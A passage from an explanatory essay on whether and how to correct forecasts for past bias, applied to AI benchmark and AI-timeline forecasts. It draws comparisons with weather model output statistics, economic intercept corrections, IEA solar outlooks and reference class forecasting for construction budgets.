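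The 2022 errors support a wide interval more strongly than a large shift. If a forecaster had only those four errors to go on, she would expect her next error to be 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 19 including her uncertainty about the bias. Her 80% interval should then extend about 24 points on either side of the shifted forecast, provided the score is far enough from 0 and 100%.

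The AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals were about the right width for benchmarks overall. The share of intervals that contained the result ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. But all forecasts for a given benchmark are scored against the same result, so these figures amount to only five tests.

Other people have needed to widen their intervals much more. Kahneman and Tversky report that outcomes typically fall outside people's 98% intervals more than 25% of the time. Telling people this does little good because they can't know how much to widen an interval. Kahneman and Tversky suggest calculating the width by multiplying the width of the interval for outcomes in the reference class by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.4, the interval for one case is 92% as wide as the interval for the class, so a moderately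 good forecaster can justify only slightly more confidence than someone who knows only the class.

People are especially overconfident about unfamiliar subjects. When Kahneman and Tversky asked for the distance between New Delhi and Peking, the true distance fell outside 28% of respondents' 98% intervals, compared with 15% for London and Tel Aviv, which are about as far apart. Respondents gave wider intervals for the less familiar pair, but not wide enough. A forecaster whose intervals are the right width for next year's benchmarks may therefore need to widen her interval for human-level AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Broad timelines* says it argues that AI timelines should span a wide range of dates and that people should plan accordingly.

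### Which past forecasts to use

The choice of class can change the measured bias several times over. The four errors from 2022 could form at least four classes that someone might defend:

| Class | Mean error | Standard error | Correction with τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.7 |
| Without MATH, as an exceptional jump | 3.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Without CIFAR-10, as a test of robustness | 16.8 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
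| MATH and MMLU only, as tests of language models | 24.0 | 13.6 | 2.9 |

The mean error ranges from 3 to 24 points across the classes, but the shrunken correction ranges only from 1.8 to 3. The classes with the largest mean errors also have the largest standard errors, so a forecaster applies a smaller fraction of those mean errors. People who disagree about which class to use may therefore agree fairly closely about the correction, as long as they agree on τ. But a standard deviation calculated from two or three errors is very unreliable, so the corrections are this close partly by luck.

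Kahneman and Tversky describe choosing a reference class as a trade-off between the number of cases and their similarity to the one being forecast. For an editor forecasting a book's sales, all hardback novels would provide plenty of data but differ too much from the book, while books by the same author are similar but few. They suggest that books on the same topic may be the best compromise. They think some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, may have hardly any relevant cases to draw on, and the same seems true of the date of human-level AI.

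Changing the units can sometimes make forecasting errors easier to compare. Kahneman and Tversky point out that development projects whose costs are hard to compare can still be compared by their percentage overruns. Similarly, a forecaster can't easily compare the arrival of a laundry-folding robot with an Olympiad gold medal, but she can compare how long each took as a share of the time forecasters expected.

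Even a well-chosen class may be out of date. Mincer and Zarnowitz say that raising forecasts by the average past error will improve future ones only if the forecasting method and the process behind the outcomes both stay basically the same. A full correction helps only if the new bias is in the same direction as the old one and more than half as large. If a forecaster corrects for an old bias of 10 points but her bias has fallen to 6, her error shrinks to 4 in the other direction. If her bias has fallen to 4, the correction leaves her with an error of 6, which is worse than making no correction. By the same rule, a correction of 2.7 points helps as long as the bias stays above about 1.4.

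Goodwin (1997), in *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression*, tested regression corrections on forecasts by 100 people. The usual correction, often called Theil's method, seriously reduced accuracy for some series because it corrected for biases that no longer applied. A version that gave recent errors more weight never made the forecasts significantly worse.

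Suppose a forecaster halves the weight of an error for each year of its age. By the end of 2025, each error from June 2022 would have about 9% of the weight of a new one, and the weighted mean of the eight errors would be 7.0 points instead of 9.1. The eight errors would then provide about as much information as five equally weighted ones, so she would also have to shrink the mean more. Blanc describes how Goodwin chose the discount rate by trying different rates on the 12 most recent forecasts, but an AI forecaster may have fewer than 12 in total.

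The benchmark can also change. OSWorld's developers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web. The 12.6-point error on OSWorld may therefore reflect changes in the benchmark as well as misjudged progress, and a correction based on it may not apply to a benchmark that stays fixed.

### Correcting the same forecast twice

A published forecast may already include a correction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's 2021 median of 2060 reflected his general view that people interested in AI and AI safety tend to have short timelines, or join the field because they do. A reader who moved 2060 later for the same reason would have corrected for the same bias twice.

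Readers can easily correct for the same error twice when a forecaster publishes both a model's output and an all-things-considered forecast. In January 2026, Lifland's median for an automated coder was about a year and a half later than his model's output. His median for artificial general intelligence, January 2035, was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A reader who knew of this omission but mistook 2035 for the model's output might subtract another year and a half and arrive at mid-2033. The same confusion about the automated coder would make their date too late.

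Journalists have confused such figures. The AI Futures Project complains that several articles compared the year it had once thought most likely with the output of its new model when every input was set to its median. These are different statistics, so the gap between them isn't a revision of the project's forecast. Some articles also attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's inputs. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

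Forecasters' direct answers can differ greatly from what a model gives when it uses their inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts forecasts from the 2022 tournament into Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI will arrive. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance by 2070, but when asked directly, they said 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Both groups' direct answers may have been too low, or they may have had good reasons to doubt the model. The difference isn't a measured bias, because the outcome isn't known yet. Epoch AI's default inputs give a median of 2036, but those inputs don't represent its all-things-considered view either.

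Forecasters and readers need to know who is making the correction. A commenter on *The usefulness of forecasts and the rationality* argued that someone with a bad forecast should fix the model behind it instead of adding a second model on top. The post's writer replied that he often had to use other people's published forecasts, which he couldn't change. He thought people who control a forecast can correct it before publishing it. Readers may also correct too readily. Fildes and Goodwin found in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that companies adjusted their statistical forecasts far too often.

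A reader can correct a forecaster's predictions without knowing how she made them, as long as he measures the errors in her *published* numbers and she doesn't change her method. If she notices the same bias and starts correcting for it herself, he will correct for it a second time unless she tells him. She can prevent this by publishing both her uncorrected and corrected dates and explaining why they differ.

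## Corrections for known bias in weather, economics, energy and construction

AI forecasters have too few resolved forecasts to show whether correcting for past errors works, but people in other fields have tried it for decades. Corrections clearly improve weather forecasts, and they seem to have made British transport budgets more realistic. In economics, they have helped over short periods and sometimes done harm over longer ones. Forecasts of solar power have been too low for years, but the organisation best known for them says most of its figures aren't forecasts.

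### Weather

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how conditions in each cell will change. The cells can be several kilometres wide, so the model may treat a valley and the hill above it as one place, and its forecasts there may have the same error every clear night. Meteorologists correct such errors with model output statistics (MOS), a method Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined in 1972. The method relates the weather at a place statistically to what the numerical model predicted. MOS developers also use earlier observations and data on local geography and climate, according to *What is MOS?*, a page from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency.

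MOS is essentially the regression correction that Mincer and Zarnowitz applied to business forecasts, with more inputs. Suppose a model's night-time forecasts for a valley are on average 2 degrees too warm, and the errors have a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Three years of daily forecasts give about 1,100 errors, so the standard error of the mean is 0.09 degrees. Under the shrinkage formula, a meteorologist who thought biases of about 1 degree were plausible should correct for 99% of the measured bias. Errors on neighbouring days are correlated, which lowers that share, but she would still have far more evidence than any AI forecaster.

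In January 1972, a forecast based on model output statistics (MOS) replaced US government forecasters' own judgement of the chance of rain, according to Dallavalle (2020), a retired supervisory meteorologist. Course notes from the University of Maryland call MOS the "gold standard" for correcting numerical forecasts under ideal circumstances.

Weather services now run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. Gneiting (2005) proposed a version of MOS for ensembles that corrects the width of the forecast distribution as well as its centre. *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) tested corrections to ensemble forecasts of temperature and wind speed. The corrected forecasts had an "obvious advantage" over the raw ones, and their intervals were about 30 to 40% wider than the range of the ensemble.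 The raw forecasts had been too similar to each other, so shifting them without widening their range would have left them overconfident.

The same comparison shows that a correction can go out of date. In an earlier test on the same forecasting system, the best method did not correct for bias. After the operators changed the system slightly, a method with a linear bias correction performed best overall. Meteorologists can cope with such changes because they can measure new forecast errors every day.

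Meteorologists still have to choose which past errors to learn from. Baran and Lakatos (2025), in *Statistical post-processing of operational dual-resolution wind-speed ensemble forecasts*, compare three ways of selecting the places whose past errors should inform a correction. Forecasters of AI progress face the same choice of reference class, but meteorologists can test all three methods on plenty of new data.

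### Economics

Economists who forecast with statistical models often add recent errors back into their next forecasts, a practice called intercept correction. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, worked out when this should help.

Suppose a lasting change in the economy makes each quarter's outcome differ from the model's forecast by a constant shift δ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. An economist who adds the latest error to her next forecast removes the shift but carries over the old noise. Her squared error then averages 2σ², compared with δ² + σ² if she leaves the forecast alone. The correction helps only if the shift is larger than σ, and it doubles her average squared error if there has been no shift.

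An economist can reduce the noise by averaging several errors. With four, her squared error falls to 1.25σ², as long as all four came after the shift. If the shift is only one quarter old, the average captures 25% of it. Waiting for more evidence makes her correction more precise but leaves the bias in place in the meantime.

Clements and Hendry tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted a model to data through 1979 and used it to forecast through early 1993. The model included a long-run relationship between the three series, which had probably changed after the recession of 1979–81 and Margaret Thatcher's new economic policies. Its forecasts kept returning towards the old relationship. Todd made a similar mistake about AI when he forecast halfway between the old pace of progress and the new one.

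The next table gives the typical size of wage forecast errors, calculated from the average errors and standard deviations that Clements and Hendry report. Each correction adds the same amount in every quarter of the forecast. The last column is for a simpler model that forecasts changes and ignores the long-run relationship.

| Quarters ahead | No correction | Adding the latest error | Adding the average of the last four errors | Simpler model |
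|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 8.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| 12 | 9.6% | 12.6% | 9.0% | 7.5% |

Both corrections worked well one quarter ahead. Three years ahead, adding the latest error cut the average error in wages from 8.9% to 3.2% but more than tripled the standard deviation, from 3.7% to 12.2%, which made the forecasts worse overall. The noise in that one error entered the forecast again every quarter and accumulated. For prices three years ahead, even the four-quarter average raised the typical error from 7.4% to 10.6%.

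Clements and Hendry's own summary is more favourable to the corrections because it adds up the squared errors for all three series. The unemployment errors were by far the largest, and they shrank when the wage and price forecasts improved. Clements and Hendry also tried correcting only the first quarter of each forecast, which added little noise but left almost all of the three-year bias in wages.

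The simpler model forecast wages two and three years ahead better than either correction did, although the original model described the earlier data better. Replacing a model can work better than correcting its output. *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2008) compares intercept corrections with several alternatives, including re-estimating the model and trying to predict the rest of a shift while it is under way.

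### Energy

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios for the coming decades. A study of the Outlooks from 1993 to 2022, described by pv magazine, found that they were largely accurate on total energy demand but greatly underestimated the growth of solar power. An analyst who pooled all the agency's errors could have missed the bias on solar.

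The highest solar capacity in any of those Outlooks was 15.5 terawatts by 2050, in the 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions. Even with no solar capacity in 2022, the world would reach that total by adding about 554 gigawatts a year, not counting replacements for old panels. The world added 553 gigawatts in 2024, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*, and 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026).

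The 2025 Outlook has lower figures than one might expect after such a record. According to pv magazine, solar additions average 540 gigawatts a year until 2035 in its Current Policies Scenario, which assumes only policies already in place. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives an average of 650 gigawatts for a second scenario. The 2025 result was 12% above the first average and 7% below the second, though one year can't refute an average over a decade. If the 540 covers 2025 to 2035, additions would have to average about 534 gigawatts over the remaining ten years to match the scenario.

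The IEA defends the Outlook by saying that it contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast" (*In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, 2025). Two of the three main scenarios show what would follow from stated conditions. If a scenario assumes no new policies and governments then adopt some, a gap between the scenario and the outcome doesn't show that the IEA reasoned badly.

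This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the whole gap as a forecast error, but it doesn't explain all of the underestimate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most energy-economy models have also overestimated the cost of renewable technologies. That error can occur even if a model's policy assumptions are right. Readers also want to know what will probably happen. After the 2025 Outlook came out, many asked which scenario was the most likely, according to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*. Readers have to judge how likely a scenario's assumptions are before they correct it for past bias, or they will confuse errors about policy with errors about technology.

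In October 2025 the IEA predicted that solar additions that year would approach 600 gigawatts, which was very close, though most of the year had already passed. It also cut its medium-term forecast of renewable growth, for 2025 to 2030, by 5%, citing lower solar additions, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). The new forecast includes about 3.6 terawatts of solar, or 600 gigawatts a year if it covers six years. A reader correcting for the old bias would raise that number just after the agency had lowered it for its own reasons. We won't know for several years whether the corrected forecast or the agency's is closer.

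Way and colleagues forecast costs with methods they had tested on more than 50 technologies, rather than adjusting the output of existing models. In such a test, called a backtest, a researcher makes a forecast using only the data available at an earlier date, then compares it with what happened. Way and colleagues' forecasts include probabilities, so they can also check whether the intervals were wide enough. They conclude that a rapid move to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels.

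Backtesting supports trusting trend-based cost forecasts over those from models that have repeatedly been too high. It is weaker evidence about how fast people will install a technology, which also depends on policy and the electricity grid. Trend methods can have biases too. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies some in the usual way of fitting S-curves, which describe how a technology spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The record on solar doesn't justify raising every clean energy forecast, since the tournament's forecasters greatly overestimated green hydrogen and carbon capture.

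### Construction

Large construction projects usually cost more than planned. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies such projects, developed reference class forecasting, a method for correcting project budgets, from Kahneman and Tversky's procedure. A planner finds similar completed projects, calculates the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate enough to give the desired chance of staying within budget. The British government calls this addition an optimism-bias uplift.

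Consultants at Oxford Global Projects, which holds Flyvbjerg's data, recalculated the figures for the UK Department for Transport in *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020). Half of the 355 rail projects in their data overran by 19% or less, and 80% overran by 60% or less. A rail project estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £119 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance. The consultants measured overruns from estimates that included no allowance for risk, so planners must remove any such allowance from their own estimates before applying the uplift.

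Their data on computing projects show that the right correction depends on the type of average being forecast. The mean overrun across 5,303 projects was 42%, but the median was zero, because a minority had very large overruns. A forecast of the median cost of a computing project therefore needs no correction, but a budget for a hundred projects should be raised substantially.

Britain made reference class forecasting compulsory for major projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with 50 earlier public projects from a government-commissioned study. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. The later projects' overruns were measured against budgets that had already been raised to allow for expected overruns, so the result means that budgets became more realistic but doesn't show that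 projects became cheaper.

The uplift also did little to make individual budgets more accurate, though it seems to have removed most of the bias. The later projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40%. With that much variation among 39 projects, the average overrun of 5% is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Reference class forecasting may not account for the whole improvement. The earlier figures come from a different study, which covered several kinds of public projects, and the government had since destroyed the records Park needed to check them. She included only projects that were complete by 2019, which leaves out some of the slowest. She also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used another method. The Americans aimed for a 70% chance of staying within budget and the British for 50%, so Park adjusted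 the British budgets to the American standard. After the adjustment, the British projects came in 5% under budget on average and the American ones 8% over. This difference of about 12 percentage points is much smaller than the 33-point fall in the before-and-after comparison.

Planners may also respond to the uplift by lowering their estimates. A planner who knows that officials will add 38% can submit an estimate of £72 million to get a budget of about £100 million. Park cites this concern and another, that managers will spend a generous budget because the money is there. Her results suggest that neither problem cancelled out the correction. If every planner had fully offset the uplift, the average overrun would have stayed near 38%. But 62% of the British projects finished within budget, more than the 50% intended. Some planners may still have offset part of the uplift. To find out, officials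 would need to track whether the estimates planners submit before the uplift have become more optimistic.

Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how well the method would work when planners understate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where political and economic motives were the main cause of error. Kahneman replied that the planner's reasons don't matter if an independent body does the checking, because the method relies on how earlier projects turned out. Park's findings support Kahneman's view. Readers of AI forecasts might likewise correct the predictions of company leaders without knowing whether those leaders are optimistic or trying to attract investors.

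Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 papers on the method and found mostly favourable results. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference class forecasting was the most accurate method early in a project, but regression methods did better once the design was finished. It offered little in Iceland, where the road administration's estimates were already fairly accurate. In a study of 57 hydroelectric dams financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad projects and some good ones, without improving overall economic performance. The method applies the same uplift to the estimated cost of every project in a class, so it can't identify which projects need it.

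Some critics reject the premise that planners are biased. Peter Love and colleagues argue that complexity, uncertainty and changes of plan explain overruns better than bias does, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. An uplift can still work if they are right, because it depends only on the size of past overruns, whatever caused them. But if changes of plan cause the overruns, the old uplifts will be too high once a government learns to prevent such changes.

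### Four conditions for a correction to work

The cases differ in how many past forecasts people can learn from, how quickly they learn the outcomes, how stable the process is, and whether forecasters change their behaviour in response to the correction.

| Forecasts | Number of past forecasts | Speed of feedback | Stability | Reaction to the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Thousands for each place | Hours to days | High until someone changes the model | None from the model |
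| Economics | Dozens | Months to years | Broken by occasional lasting shifts | Economists can change their models |
| Solar power | One Outlook a year | Years to decades | Costs and policies keep changing | The agency can change its methods |
| Construction | Dozens to hundreds for most project types | Years | Overruns have persisted for decades | Planners can lower their estimates |
| AI benchmarks, about a year ahead | A few independent ones a year | Months | The bias has changed size and direction | Forecasters read about past errors and adjust |
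| Date of human-level AI | None resolved | Possibly decades | Unknown | Forecasters adjust, by unknown amounts |

A correction can succeed without meeting all four conditions. Construction planners wait years for each result, but many projects finish every year and overruns have persisted for a long time. The consultants for the Department for Transport think 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for a useful reference class. Economists have fewer forecasts and their biases are less stable, but their corrections can still help because they learn within months when a bias has shifted.

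Benchmark forecasting is most like economic forecasting because feedback is fast and biases can appear suddenly, as they did in 2022. An average of recent errors may improve the next year's forecasts if the bias is large compared with the noise, but errors that all come from one jump in language models are weaker evidence than errors from four separate quarters of wage data. Old errors also become less useful once forecasters react to them. Correcting Steinhardt's 2023 predictions by the full 2022 error would have made them worse, because they were already more accurate.

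Forecasts of human-level AI meet none of the conditions for these corrections. The correction used in weather forecasting requires a track record, which doesn't exist here, and the one used in planning requires a class of similar events, which may not exist either. A forecaster might instead use the errors in benchmark forecasts, but the British wage forecasts show that it is risky to project short-range errors far into the future.

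Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone needs 100 units of progress and expects 5 a year, which puts it 20 years away. The first year brings 8. If that was a single jump, she still expects 5 a year, and the remaining 92 units will take 18.4 years instead of 19. She should move her date about seven months earlier. If progress has permanently sped up to 8 units a year, the remaining units will take 11.5 years, and she should move her date seven and a half years earlier. Her error was 3 units in either case, and she may need several more years of results to learn which correction was right.
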